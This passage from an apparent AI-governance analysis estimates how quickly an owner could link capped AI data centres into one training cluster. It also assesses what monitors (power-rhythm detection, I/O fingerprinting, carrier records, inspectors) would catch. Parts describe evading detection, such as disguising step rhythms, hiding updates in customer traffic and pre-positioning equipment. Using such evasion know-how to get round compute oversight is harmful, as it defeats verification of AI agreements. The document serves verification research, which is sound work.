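If a link in the new-cable case needs both a 10 km lateral and a new 200 km route, separate crews can build them at the same time, so the link is ready when the slower one is finished. The estimates below assume the owner already has the optical equipment, which could otherwise take 6 to 15 months to arrive.

A company might need 14 days to survey the lateral's route and 45 to get permission from landowners and the road authority. Burying the conduit at 13 km per month takes another 23 days. Crews then need about 7 days to install, splice and test the cable, and 10 to turn up the optical channels. The total is 99 days if the cable is in store, or 171 if the company has to order it after the survey and wait 20 weeks. The spare-fiber case allows 60 days for a short lateral, which is consistent with these figures if the lateral is 2 or 3 km long, the cable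 is in store and the company only has to give the regulator a simple notice.

The 200 km route needs three spans of about 67 km and therefore two amplifier huts. If it crosses federal land and the review takes as long as the bureau's did, permits take at least 26 months. Construction at 13 km per month takes another 15 months and testing about 3, for a total of 44. If the company gets every permit within a year, as Zayo's plan for California assumed, and builds as fast as Zayo did in its best six months, the total is 23 months.

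The cable shortage doesn't lengthen either estimate for the long route, because even ribbon cable ordered at the start would arrive in about 14 months, while crews were still digging or waiting for permits. On the lateral, waiting for cable can take longer than everything else combined.

A government would start with a survey of about two weeks. If it put three times as many workers on the route as Zayo had in its best six months, and progress grew in proportion, crews would cover 78 km per month, close to the rate Spread Networks achieved. They would bury 200 km in 77 days and need about 12 more to splice, test and turn up the link, for a total of about 103 days including the survey. A link using surface cable could be ready in about 30 days: 5 for a survey, 20 to place and equip two containers as huts, and 5 to turn up the channels.

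| Situation | 10 km lateral | 200 km route |
|---|---|---|
| Company, long federal review | Unlikely for a short lateral | About 44 months |
| Company, quick permits, cable in store | 99 days | About 23 months |
| Company, quick permits, cable in 20 weeks | 171 days | About 23 months |
| Company, quick permits, cable in a year | 396 days | About 23 months |
| Government order, buried cable | About 20 days | About 103 days |
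| Government order, cable on the surface | About 12 days | About 30 days |

The company figures come mostly from one builder working in difficult terrain, so laying cable along a flat route through farmland could be much faster. The government figures are estimates and depend on good organization. Bad weather alone could double the time it takes to bury cable, as it did for Zayo during its second winter in California.

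A company that starts building a 200 km route on the day it decides to break the limit gains nothing from it, even with quick permits, because a single site would finish the training run in 292 days, before the route is ready. A lateral helps if the cable is delivered within a few months. Under a government order, both the route and the lateral would be ready early enough to shorten the run considerably.

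Cost would not slow either owner down. The California section cost $42.2 million, or about $136,000 per km, more than twice the per-km cost Epoch AI used in the estimate for its ring. At the California price, all five routes and laterals would cost about $143 million, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of the chips.

Sites are also becoming less likely to need new cable. Those near Umatilla, Prineville and Reno now have a long-haul route with spare conduits nearby. Zayo's AI-related projects cover more than 15,000 route miles, according to Data Center Frontier. A site could also avoid building a new lateral if the cable it already uses to serve customers has a free fiber pair.

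### Undersea cable

An undersea route is the slowest option for a government in a hurry. Microsoft and Facebook announced MAREA, their 6,600 km cable between Virginia and Spain, in May 2016. Ships finished laying it in September 2017, and it entered service in early 2018, about 21 months after the announcement. Planning began before the announcement, so the whole project took longer.

Laying undersea cable is fairly quick, because a ship can cover many kilometers a day. Most of the time goes into surveying the seabed, getting permission to land in each country, and manufacturing the cable and its underwater amplifiers. Crossings of up to about 300 km are simpler because they can work without these amplifiers. Only a few companies make undersea cable, and the specialized ships are often booked far ahead. A government could waive its own permits and take over a ship, but it would still need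 suitable cable and, if the other end lies abroad, the other country's consent.

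## From a working link to a trained model

Link time ends when test data crosses the fiber without errors. The owner then has five connected sites that still run as separate clusters. Engineers have to join the sites' networks, get matching software running everywhere, copy the model and its data, free the chips from other work and run trials. This might take two days if the owner has rehearsed it, or six weeks or more if not. The training run then takes about two months, which is most of the breakout time in the fastest cases.

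### Joining the networks without losing data

AI clusters exchange data by remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory. This is fast but works poorly when the network loses packets, the small units in which it sends data. After a loss, the sender usually resends everything from the missing packet onward, and on a long link it has already sent a lot by the time it learns of the loss. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta loses packets between regions at more than 20 times the rate inside a building.

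Congestion is a common cause. Thousands of chips start sending gradients at the same moment, and the link between sites usually has less capacity than the networks inside them. When a switch's queue grows, the switch can mark packets as a signal to slow down, or send a pause signal to the equipment feeding it. Both signals take time to arrive. On an 83 km link the round trip takes about 0.9 milliseconds, and at 32 Tbit/s another 3.6 GB arrives in that time. On a 300 km link, about 12 GB would arrive. The owner therefore needs switches with large memories, called deep buffers, at the edge of each site.

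The traffic also has to spread evenly over the available channels. Networks normally assign each data flow to a path by a calculation on its addresses, which is almost like choosing at random. With 40 large flows and 40 channels, random assignment would leave about 15 channels empty while others carried two or more flows. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross* that training flows can land on the same channel even more often, because flows that start together tend to have similar identifiers. To separate the flows, they changed how the network software numbers them, but they tested this only in an emulated network.

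Inside a building, engineers can avoid the problem by scattering each flow's packets over all paths, but over a long link this can slow traffic down. Li, Golden and colleagues cite an Nvidia network card that tracks at most 512 packets per connection, or about 2 MB, which limits each connection to 16 Gbit/s when the delay is one millisecond. In their tests with coils of up to 500 km of fiber, exchanges of 2 GB messages needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. An owner therefore can't simply copy the settings that work inside a site.

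### The WhiteFiber and GeoPipe tests

WhiteFiber, an American company that rents out AI computing power, joined two data centers 83 km apart with equipment from the network supplier DriveNets. In July it reported 111.2 Tbit/s over dark fiber, using only part of the available spectrum (WhiteFiber 2026). *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim) gives a later figure of 136 Tbit/s in one direction. Both figures are more than three times the 32 Tbit/s that the trillion-parameter example needs when sites stop and wait. The round trip took 0.9 milliseconds, close to the 0.83 milliseconds light needs to travel through the fiber and back.

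Inside each data center, the DriveNets system cuts traffic into small cells and spreads them evenly over all links. Haim, who works for DriveNets, concedes that it cannot extend over a long-distance link. The design instead puts deep-buffer switches at the edge of each site and balances individual connections across the fibers. According to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*, the sites have redundant fiber, which carries both storage traffic and traffic between chips.

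Haim claims that training across the two sites ran at close to single-site speed, both for pretraining and for methods that require more communication. But the comparison used one rack of chips at each site (DriveNets 2026), so it is good evidence for the network design but weak evidence about a run with 100,000 chips per site. DriveNets presented the project as a live commercial network, while WhiteFiber called the same results R&D testing ahead of a commercial launch.

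In *GeoPipe*, a Chinese test, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) spread 64 Huawei Ascend 910B chips over three sites, with a total of 3.2 Tbit/s over 120 km. The optical equipment between the sites had large buffers and could send pause signals. When the team deliberately caused congestion by halving a switch port's speed from 400 to 200 Gbit/s, no packets had to be resent.

Each GeoPipe site held only some of the model's layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Text passes through the layers at one site, and the intermediate results then cross the fiber to the next. The software divides each batch into small pieces so that all sites can work at once, but chips still sit idle when a result arrives late. GeoPipe sends extra pieces ahead at the start of each step to keep the chips busy, which takes more memory. On models with 13 and 72 billion parameters, this cut the share of time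 chips sat idle by up to 79 percent and shortened steps by about 9 percent compared with a standard schedule.

Pipelining, which puts different layers of a model in different places, could help an owner train a mixture of experts. The gradient traffic for such a model grows with the number of experts, but the traffic between layers does not. On a test cluster of 128 H100s joined by a link with very low bandwidth, Li, Golden and colleagues trained a model with 128 experts 49 percent faster with pipelining. For ordinary models with large batches, keeping a full copy of the model at each site worked better.

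### Software, data and trial runs

Matching the software across sites is easiest when they all have the same chips. Nvidia's public training library, Megatron-Core, supports training across data centers. It combines gradients within each site, exchanges the results between sites, then distributes the new total within each site, so the long link carries only about one copy of the gradient. Combining sites with chips from different makers takes more work. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do it. The simpler one relays data through the machines' ordinary processors, and the faster one moves it directly between the AI chips. The owner also has to give slower sites a smaller share of each batch, or the faster ones will wait for them.

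Copying the model takes little time. A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, contains the weights and the optimizer's working values. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint for the trillion-parameter example is 14 TB. A 1.6 Tbit/s link can send it in 70 seconds, and a 16 Gbit/s link in about two hours.

The training text is larger, at about 670 TB for 167 trillion tokens of four bytes each, but each site needs only its own fifth, or 134 TB. Sending that takes 11 minutes at 1.6 Tbit/s and 19 hours at 16 Gbit/s. The owner can also deliver each site's share on a few disks before the link is ready.

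Starting a large job takes minutes. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) found that jobs with more than 100 chips at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, usually took six to seven minutes to start. One job on 11,520 chips spent 3 minutes and 13 seconds loading its checkpoint. Setting up the connections between chips can take longer with unsuitable software. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where this took 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta needed only about 200 seconds for 98,000 chips after customizing its software.

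Before any of this, the owner has to stop other training jobs and move or drop the customers the chips are serving. This can take hours if the owner doesn't care about keeping those customers, but might take several days if it does.

Trial runs are harder to predict. Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff saying they did several "very large de-risking runs" for GPT-4.5. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary of the same podcast, says planning and de-risking began a year before training. Much of that year probably went into the model itself, so it is a poor estimate of how long integration alone takes. The run still had problems once it began. At one point the team's status tracker showed an estimated training time of two years, which came down only as engineers fixed faults.

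Some of those faults caused a crash only once in 100 or 1,000 steps. A one-day trial with 10-second steps runs 8,640 of them, so it would probably reveal such a bug, but finding the cause can take longer. In one Meta run on 32,000 chips, faulty numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. *BootSeer* describes a job on 4,864 chips that went through 26 full startups, ten of them for debugging, in 21 hours.

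### Recovering from faults on 500,000 chips

Meta expects a failure about every 18 minutes in a run on 100,000 chips. In ordinary synchronous training, each failure stops every chip while the whole job restarts from its last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart after each failure would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent.

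Their alternative divides the cluster into replicas of a few thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. The recovering replica fetches the current weights from its neighbors and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80 percent.

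At five times the size, failures would come every 3.6 minutes. A full restart takes longer than that, so an ordinary synchronous run would hardly make progress. Even if each failure stalled all the sites for only 3 minutes, just 17 percent of the time would be left for training. Five sites together would then train no faster than one site alone, which loses 3 minutes in every 18.

The 93.4 percent that Google reported for Gemini 2.5 suggests that an owner can do much better. At several failures an hour, each one stopped training for roughly a minute. With one-minute stalls, five linked sites would train 72 percent of the time and a single site 94 percent. The sites' joint efficiency, which is their speed when linked divided by the sum of their speeds when training separately, would be about 0.76. Newer chips would raise this efficiency, because each one replaces two or more H100s, leaving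 fewer devices that can fail.

Low-communication training would also help, because a failure at one site need not stop the other four. Even an owner with plenty of fiber might therefore choose it.

In a favorable case, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart at over 96 percent of its single-site speed. That run used only 3,072 chips, so frequent failures were hardly a problem. A joint efficiency of 0.75 to 0.95 seems reasonable for an owner whose software recovers quickly from failures. Without such software, linking five sites could be pointless, no matter how good the fiber is.

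### How long integration takes

No operator appears to have published how long it took to get from a working link to productive training. The closest is a WhiteFiber engineer's remark that the company's result took "months of precise, disciplined engineering." Those months included designing and testing a new product, and WhiteFiber doesn't break the time down. The GeoPipe paper gives no setup time.

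An estimate therefore has to come from the separate steps. The day counts below are rough judgments.

| Step | Rehearsed owner | Owner starting from scratch | Possible before the link works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and tune the networks | 1 day | 21 days | Only as a rehearsal on coils of fiber |
| Match chips and software | Already done | 21 days | Yes |
| Copy the training data | Already done | Up to 1 day | Yes, on disks |
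| Copy the weights | Minutes | Up to 2 hours | Only an early version |
| Free the chips | A few hours | 3 days | Yes |
| Trial runs | 1 day | 21 days | Only within single sites |
| Time after the link works | 2 days | 42 days | |

The second owner's steps add up to more than 42 days, but one team can adapt the software while another tunes the network. If WhiteFiber's "months" are typical, 42 days is too low for an inexperienced company. It is probably too high for Google or OpenAI, which have already trained models on several clusters.

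### How long the run takes

The run times of 292 days for one site and 58 days for five assume that the chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed. In published measurements, Nvidia's chips reached 49 to 51 percent of their rated speed while running, and Meta's replicas trained 80 percent of the time, which together give about 40 percent. The two runs would take 389 and 78 days at 30 percent, and 234 and 47 days at 50 percent.

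A single site can legally reach any total number of operations by running longer, unless the treaty also limits training runs. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations, one site in the illustrative cases would have to stop after about seven hours. *Article IV*, the version of that rule on the book's website, would also require developers to report in advance any run above 10^22 operations, with the training code and an estimate of the run's size. The treaty's inspectorate could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

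### Starting at one site and adding the rest

If one site starts on the day of the decision and the other four join later, the total time depends on four quantities:

- T1, the time one site would need alone
- L, the link time
- N, the number of sites
- e, their joint efficiency

By day L, the first site has done L days of its own work, which leaves T1 − L. All sites together work N × e times as fast as one, so the rest takes (T1 − L)/(N × e) days:

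T = L + (T1 − L)/(N × e)

With T1 = 292, N = 5 and e = 1, a link time (L) of 20 days gives 20 + 272/5, or about 74 days. A link time of 100 days gives 100 + 192/5, or about 138 days. If integration delays the other sites further, L has to include that delay too.

| Day the other sites join | Total with e = 1 | Total with e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 days | 78 days |
| 20 | 74 days | 93 days |
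| 100 | 138 days | 151 days |
| 200 | 218 days | 225 days |
| 292 | 292 days | 292 days |

Subtracting T from T1 gives the time that linking saves:

time saved = (T1 − L) × (1 − 1/(N × e))

This falls to zero when L reaches T1, because the first site has then finished the model alone. It is also zero when N × e is 1, as in the example with 3-minute stalls. With e = 1, each extra day of link time adds only 0.8 days to the total, because the first site keeps training while the others wait. A rule that delayed the link by 100 days would therefore give the other parties at most 80 more days of breakout time.

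Link time matters more when there are more sites. With ten sites and the same 20-day link, the total falls from 74 days to 47, almost half of which is spent waiting for the link. Link time matters less for a larger training run. One site would need eight years to do 10^28 operations, so an owner with that goal would gain a lot even from a cable route that takes two years to build.

Adding sites to a run in progress is technically easy if each one holds a full copy of the model. The first site can use the full batch of about 330 million tokens from the beginning, at 50 seconds per step. When the other four join, the software divides the same batch among all five sites and the step shortens to 10 seconds. *Libra* (2026) shows that the calculation stays mathematically the same, so engineers don't have to change the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

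According to *LiveR* (2026), standard training software has to stop and restart when chips join. *DynaTrain* (2026) cut the interruption to 1.9 seconds in a small test, but even a 10-minute restart would be trivial in a two-month run. Low-communication training also allows chips to be added during a run. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), sites could join or leave at every 100-step round, though the model had only about 700 million parameters.

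### Breakout time in the three cases

The low values below assume that the owner has rehearsed, integration takes 2 days and joint efficiency is 0.95. The high values assume that the owner starts from scratch, integration takes 42 days and joint efficiency is 0.75. In every row, one site starts training on the day of the decision.

| Case | Link time | Day the other sites join | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
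| Backbone, low | 1 day | 3 | 64 days |
| Backbone, high | 5 days | 47 | 112 days |
| Spare fiber, low: government order, equipment from other routes | 25 days | 27 | 83 days |
| Spare fiber, high: new contract, equipment in 15 months | 495 days | Too late to help | 292 days |
| New cable, low: government order, cable on the surface | 30 days | 32 | 87 days |
| New cable, high: 200 km route with a long federal review | About 44 months | Too late to help | 292 days |

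The low values differ by only 23 days because the training run takes up most of the time in all three cases. For a well-prepared government, it therefore matters little whether the sites already have a backbone or need new cable. The high values differ much more. A company without a backbone may gain nothing from linking, in which case its breakout time is the time one site needs.

If low-communication training lets the sites use their existing customer connections, all three cases have about the same breakout time as the backbone case. The estimates stop at the end of pretraining. Most developers then spend weeks on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that is useful for a particular purpose would take somewhat longer.

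### What lawful preparation changes

Most of the work before a breakout also has an ordinary commercial purpose. A company can buy deep-buffer switches, keep copies of its training data at every site and hold spare transponders for repairs. WhiteFiber already sells cross-site training as a product called Continuum and claims customers can add sites without rebuilding anything.

The owner can rehearse the joint run with 20,000 H100-equivalents at each of the five sites, for a total of 100,000, the amount allowed at one site. The rehearsal would use the same links, switches and software as the real run. It would reveal most configuration mistakes, though failures would occur only a fifth as often as in the full cluster.

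One site can also begin the model before the decision. Under a plain site cap this is legal, and on the day of the decision the owner already has a partly trained model. If the site has trained for P days by then, the formula becomes:

T = L + (T1 − P − L)/(N × e)

The table below applies this to companies that have to work at a commercial pace. "Prepared" means the company has rehearsed the software and has the fiber rights, permits, cable and equipment it needs. The last column adds a lawful run that is half finished, with 146 days of training done.

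| Case | Unprepared | Prepared | Prepared, with the model half trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 112 days | 64 days | 33 days |
| Spare fiber, equipment otherwise in 6 months | 274 days | 88 days | 57 days |
| New cable, 10 km lateral only | 234 days | 95 days | 64 days |
| New cable, 200 km route | 292 days | 64 days if the route is already in service | 33 days if the route is already in service |

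For the backbone owner, all of the gain in the second column comes from rehearsed software, which shortens integration and reduces the time lost to faults. For the owner near spare fiber, most of the gain comes from stored equipment and rights to the fiber. A company that has to build the 200 km route would still face many months of digging, even with permits and a stock of cable. To avoid that delay, it would have to finish the route before the decision, which would put it in the same position as the backbone owner.

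The half-trained model saves each prepared owner another 31 days. A training-run limit like the one in *Article IV* would remove most of that saving, because a site could lawfully complete only the first seven hours of a 292-day run.

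## What other parties would see, and when

Warning time starts only when other parties understand what the owner is doing, whereas breakout time starts when the owner decides to do it. Some early evidence appears in suppliers' order books, permit files and carriers' records, but nearly all of it also fits ordinary business. Evidence that is harder to explain as ordinary business appears once the sites train together, and by then a well-prepared owner needs only about two more months.

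Outsiders can see some signs without anyone's permission but need access to see others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its consent, and those that need special rules for the hardware. Governments can read permit files and satellite images at any time. They need consent to put an inspector in a data center, and a treaty has to secure that consent in advance.

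### Signs before the link works

The table covers two owners, a company and a government, both with sites near spare fiber. The company signs a new contract, builds short laterals to connect its sites, and waits six months for equipment. The government already has fiber at its sites and takes equipment from other routes.

| Sign | Company | Government | Who could see it | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
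| Equipment order | Day 14 | None | Suppliers | Intelligence, or sales reports |
| Contract or order for fiber | Day 59 | Day 4 | Carrier | Intelligence, or access to its records |
| Permits and digging for laterals | Days 59 to 119 | None | Local people, permit offices | Public data |
| Work in amplifier huts | Finished by day 215 | Days 4 to 20 | Carrier staff, local people | Intelligence |
| New connections at the sites | By day 215 | By day 20 | Site staff | Inspectors |
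| Traffic between the sites | Trials from day 225, full run from day 267 | Trials from day 25, full run from day 27 | Owner, sometimes the carrier | Inspectors or intelligence |
| Lost customer service | By day 267 | By day 27 | Customers | Public data |
| Staff who talk | Any day | Any day | Whomever they tell | A safe way to report |

Suppliers see an order on the day the owner places it, but they may not know which route the equipment is for. Orders for a ring of five links would be easy to overlook, whether for transponders or cable. The ring needs 20 to 400 transponders, while a large operator's network may contain 10,000. An owner who bought everything a year earlier places no order after deciding to link the sites. Outsiders are more likely to notice a government that diverts equipment or cable from other customers, because those customers lose deliveries or working circuits.

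Permit files are public in the United States, and they can appear years before a route opens. The Bureau of Land Management's assessment of Zayo's route described the path and construction methods more than three years before Zayo finished. But a permit file usually names the builder but not its customers, and Zayo itself described its main customer only as a large internet company. If a government waives the permits, there is also no public file.

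Local people can see digging within days. Satellites can show a long trench, but not what the cable in it is for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly by their cooling equipment. Each site in the illustrative cases is ten times that size. But amplifier huts are small and need no such cooling, and adding equipment to an existing hut changes nothing on the outside.

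The fastest way to build a new route is to unroll hundreds of kilometers of cable along a roadside and power it from diesel generators in shipping containers. This is also the most conspicuous way, because commercial builders don't normally work like this. Someone would probably notice within a week or two, although a government could present the project as an emergency repair or a military exercise.

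Carrier records are more informative than construction because they identify both ends of a connection. A contract for fiber between two large AI sites considerably narrows the link's possible purposes. The carrier's government can usually demand these records, while a foreign government would need intelligence or a treaty right. An owner that uses a private backbone has no such contract.

At the site, an inspector could see new cables entering the building, racks of transponders, and deep-buffer switches. The inspector could work out the link's maximum capacity by counting the transponders. For example, 40 transponders at 800 Gbit/s can carry 32 Tbit/s. But in the government example, only seven days pass between the end of installation and the start of joint training, so an inspector who visits once a month has about a one-in-four chance of arriving in that week.

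### Signs once the sites train together

Traffic volume is a useful sign of linked training if the sites exchange gradients at every step. In the trillion-parameter example, they would then send about 100 times as much data as a site that serves text to customers. Low-communication training sends only about as much data as serving customers does, so an observer has to look at where the data goes.

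On a leased wavelength, the carrier knows both ends and may be able to measure within minutes how full the channel is. Encryption hides the traffic's content but not its destination. On dark fiber or a private backbone, only the owner sees the traffic, so outsiders depend on inspectors or intelligence.

Customers could notice within hours if the owner took 500,000 H100-equivalents off inference all at once. Slow responses, lower usage limits and canceled contracts would show up in public complaints and on status pages. But outages and new model launches produce the same complaints, and an owner can move customers off gradually or serve them from other sites. If the chips were already training separate models, only the company's own researchers would lose computing capacity.

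Staff can reveal the purpose of the work at any stage. MIRI argues that a training network of tens of thousands of small nodes could not stay secret, because technicians would have to visit every node and some would report it. The argument is weaker for five declared sites, where crews can install ordinary equipment without knowing what it is for. Perhaps only a few dozen network and training engineers would have to know its purpose.

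The more people know about the plan, the more likely it is that someone reports it. If each of 50 people independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With 500 people it is more than 99 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues who fear the same punishment don't decide independently. A report also has to reach the other parties and convince them.

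### Whether power use would reveal a joint run

In ordinary synchronous training, thousands of chips draw high power while they compute, then less while they wait for one another. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that every few seconds large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes swings of tens of MW that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds, with smaller swings for inference.

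With 10-second steps, the five-site example falls within that range. If all five sites stop and wait for the same exchange, their power use should drop at the same moments. The effect should be weaker if the sites send gradients in the background, and it could almost disappear with low-communication training, because each site then runs many steps at its own pace.

That power readings from separate sites would give away a forbidden training run is still a conjecture. The closest test comes from a study of grid reliability. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, simulated three data centers of 200 to 250 MW on a model power grid. Their method has three steps:

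1. Take a power reading at each site every second and subtract the average of the last 30 seconds, which leaves only the fast changes.
2. Calculate how much of the variation at all three sites a single common pattern explains. The result is one-third if the sites vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together.
3. Add up how far this share exceeds its normal level, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

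The alarm went off in 52 percent of the 102 time windows in which the sites moved together and in 20.8 percent of the 668 normal windows. That is about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones. It detected five of the 13 synchronized episodes.

The researchers attribute the false alarms to the 30-second window over which they measured the variation. Similar cooling cycles at the simulated sites also raised the normal level from 0.33 to 0.52, so the researchers set the alarm to count only the excess over 0.52. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) explains that shared weather, common job scheduling and disturbances that travel through the grid can also make sites vary together. The correlation of about 0.4 between sites in its simulation was assumed, not measured.

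The detection test also gives little evidence about whether an inspector could tell joint training from those other causes, because it counted a window as synchronized whenever the power use of at least two sites was strongly correlated, whatever the reason. However, the test used only 800 seconds of data, while a treaty inspector could compare sites for days, with 8,640 steps per day at 10 seconds a step. Grid operators have no ready tool for this comparison, according to *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026).

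Monitoring one site with a power meter is a better-developed idea. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that identifies training by the regular rhythm of its steps and tracks that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulated data, with an operator who didn't try to hide, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

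The false-alarm rate was 1 percent per five-minute window, so a site with no large training run would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine many windows before concluding that a site is hosting one. They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. With the most effective disguise, 13 percent of runs escaped detection over a full day, but small experiments suggest that an operator using it would need about 93 percent more computing power to train an equally good model.

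A site cap allows training at each site, so detecting training at one site wouldn't show that it is linked to others. Inspectors would have to compare the training rhythms of several sites. In a joint run, every step waits for the slowest chip at any site, so all five rhythms should speed up and slow down together. A fault that stops the whole run should also make power use drop at all five sites at once, whereas independent jobs would stop at different times. With a failure every 3.6 minutes, inspectors could see about 400 of these simultaneous drops a day. Nobody appears to have tested either comparison.

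Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds per step, so they would have to extend the search to find the 10-second steps in the example. Batteries that smooth a site's power use for the grid would also weaken the signal, but an inspector could measure the power between the battery and the chips, or the power flowing in and out of the battery.

### What inspectors could add

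Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include inspections on demand, five include tamper-proof cameras and five protect whistleblowers.

Between inspectors' visits, cameras could record technicians installing transponders or bringing a new cable into the building. An inspector could review the pictures the same day, but they cannot show what the cable carries.

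An inspection on demand, also called a challenge inspection, lets one party send inspectors to a site it suspects. MIRI's proposal would let the US and China request these inspections or carry them out at random. Inspectors could compare the site's job schedules, network counters and number of active chips with what the owner declared. They would need access quickly, because a prepared backbone owner finishes linking its sites in 64 days, and a month's delay by the host would use up almost half of that time.

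A treaty can discourage delay. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. Other parties could then respond without proving what happened inside the building.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Security features in chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters could provide more precise evidence. A determined state could probably get around those three until researchers solve the remaining technical problems.

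The most direct way to catch a joint run would be to record everything that enters or leaves a site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this. It sits on every connection between the AI cluster and the outside world and works as follows:

1. The device replaces the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as unused header fields, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule.
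2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The owner keeps the data itself.
4. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. There, trusted computers check whether the declared work really produced it.

Random checks of a site's outgoing data could expose a joint run quickly. If half of that data consists of model updates that the owner has declared as customer traffic, ten samples would have a 99.9 percent chance of including some update data. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, a site sends only about 0.7 Gbit/s of updates alongside 16 Gbit/s of customer traffic, but a hundred samples would still have an almost 99 percent chance of including some.

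The owner might try to hide the updates inside text for customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way, even if inspectors rerun its work to check it. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips could leak about 20 Mbit/s, one thirty-fifth of what the compressed updates need. This channel is therefore a serious problem for preventing the theft of a finished model, but a much smaller one for detecting a linked cluster.

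The device does not exist yet, and Cankaya and colleagues write that the design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a single connection at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 Gbit/s. They argue that existing network equipment can do each part of the job at full speed, and that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design also depends on the site having no other outside connection, which someone would have to verify by physical inspection.

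*If you can't trust then verify* proposes a similar scheme called the Glass Perimeter, in which a splitter gives both parties a copy of the light in each fiber. The scheme is also at an early stage.

Such recorders are harder to use on links between data centers. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (Cankaya, 2026), a reader asked whether the system would have to forbid training across several data centers. Cankaya called this a "tricky edge case" because of the enormous amount of data and the difficulty of securing the links. He suggested sampling fibers at random, so that the owner can't predict which one inspectors will check. He also expected very large single sites to make training across data centers unnecessary, but a cap on site size would make it more necessary.

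The same reader suggested comparing hashes of the data leaving one site with hashes of the data arriving at another. Under a site cap, inspectors could use this to learn which sites exchange data without seeing the data itself.

### From seeing a link to proving a violation

Companies build fast links between AI sites to make backups, move finished models to other regions and spread customer traffic. They can also use the links in reinforcement learning, to send updated weights to several sites and collect the results. A new link is therefore weak evidence that the sites are being joined into one training cluster, even if its capacity is far greater than a training run would need.

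Suppose companies open 100 such links in a year and one belongs to a violator. A test that catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary links would raise about five false alarms, and only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. Requiring a positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise that share to 77 percent. The second test would help much less if the same innocent cause could trigger both, such as a surge of customers that increases both traffic and power use.

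Even clear evidence of joint training might not prove a violation, because the sites could be running a lawful rehearsal with 20,000 H100-equivalents each. Traffic between the sites depends on the model's size and how often they exchange updates, so it doesn't directly show how many chips are taking part. Inspectors would also have to establish how each site is using its other 80,000 H100-equivalents.

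Before other parties can respond to a link between sites, someone has to notice that it exists or has changed. Analysts then have to conclude that the sites are training together with more computing power than the treaty allows, and governments have to agree on what to do. Carrier records might reveal a new or changed link within a day, but analysts could take weeks to reach their conclusion without access to the sites.

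Cankaya calls the middle stage the attribution problem. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a faulty device or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but if they routinely excuse faults, a violator can explain away cheating as a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn its typical errors, then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a clear finding.

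A commenter on the draft objects that the false-alarm rate limits what any such procedure can prove. If inspectors see unexplained anomalies every week, a violator only has to look as unreliable as everyone else. It would help to use checks whose errors have independent causes, and to reduce the number of alarms before the treaty takes effect.

### Warning time in the three cases

The estimates below assume that other parties recognize the violation 30 days after joint training starts if there are no inspectors, and five days after it starts if there are resident inspectors and working traffic records. In the first case, intelligence services spend the 30 days combining evidence from traffic, customer complaints and reports from staff. In the second, it takes one day to notice the exchange and four to rule out a lawful explanation. If intelligence services miss the run completely, there is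 no warning.

With J for the day the other sites join and D for the delay before recognition, the breakout formula gives:

warning time = (T1 − J)/(N × e) − D

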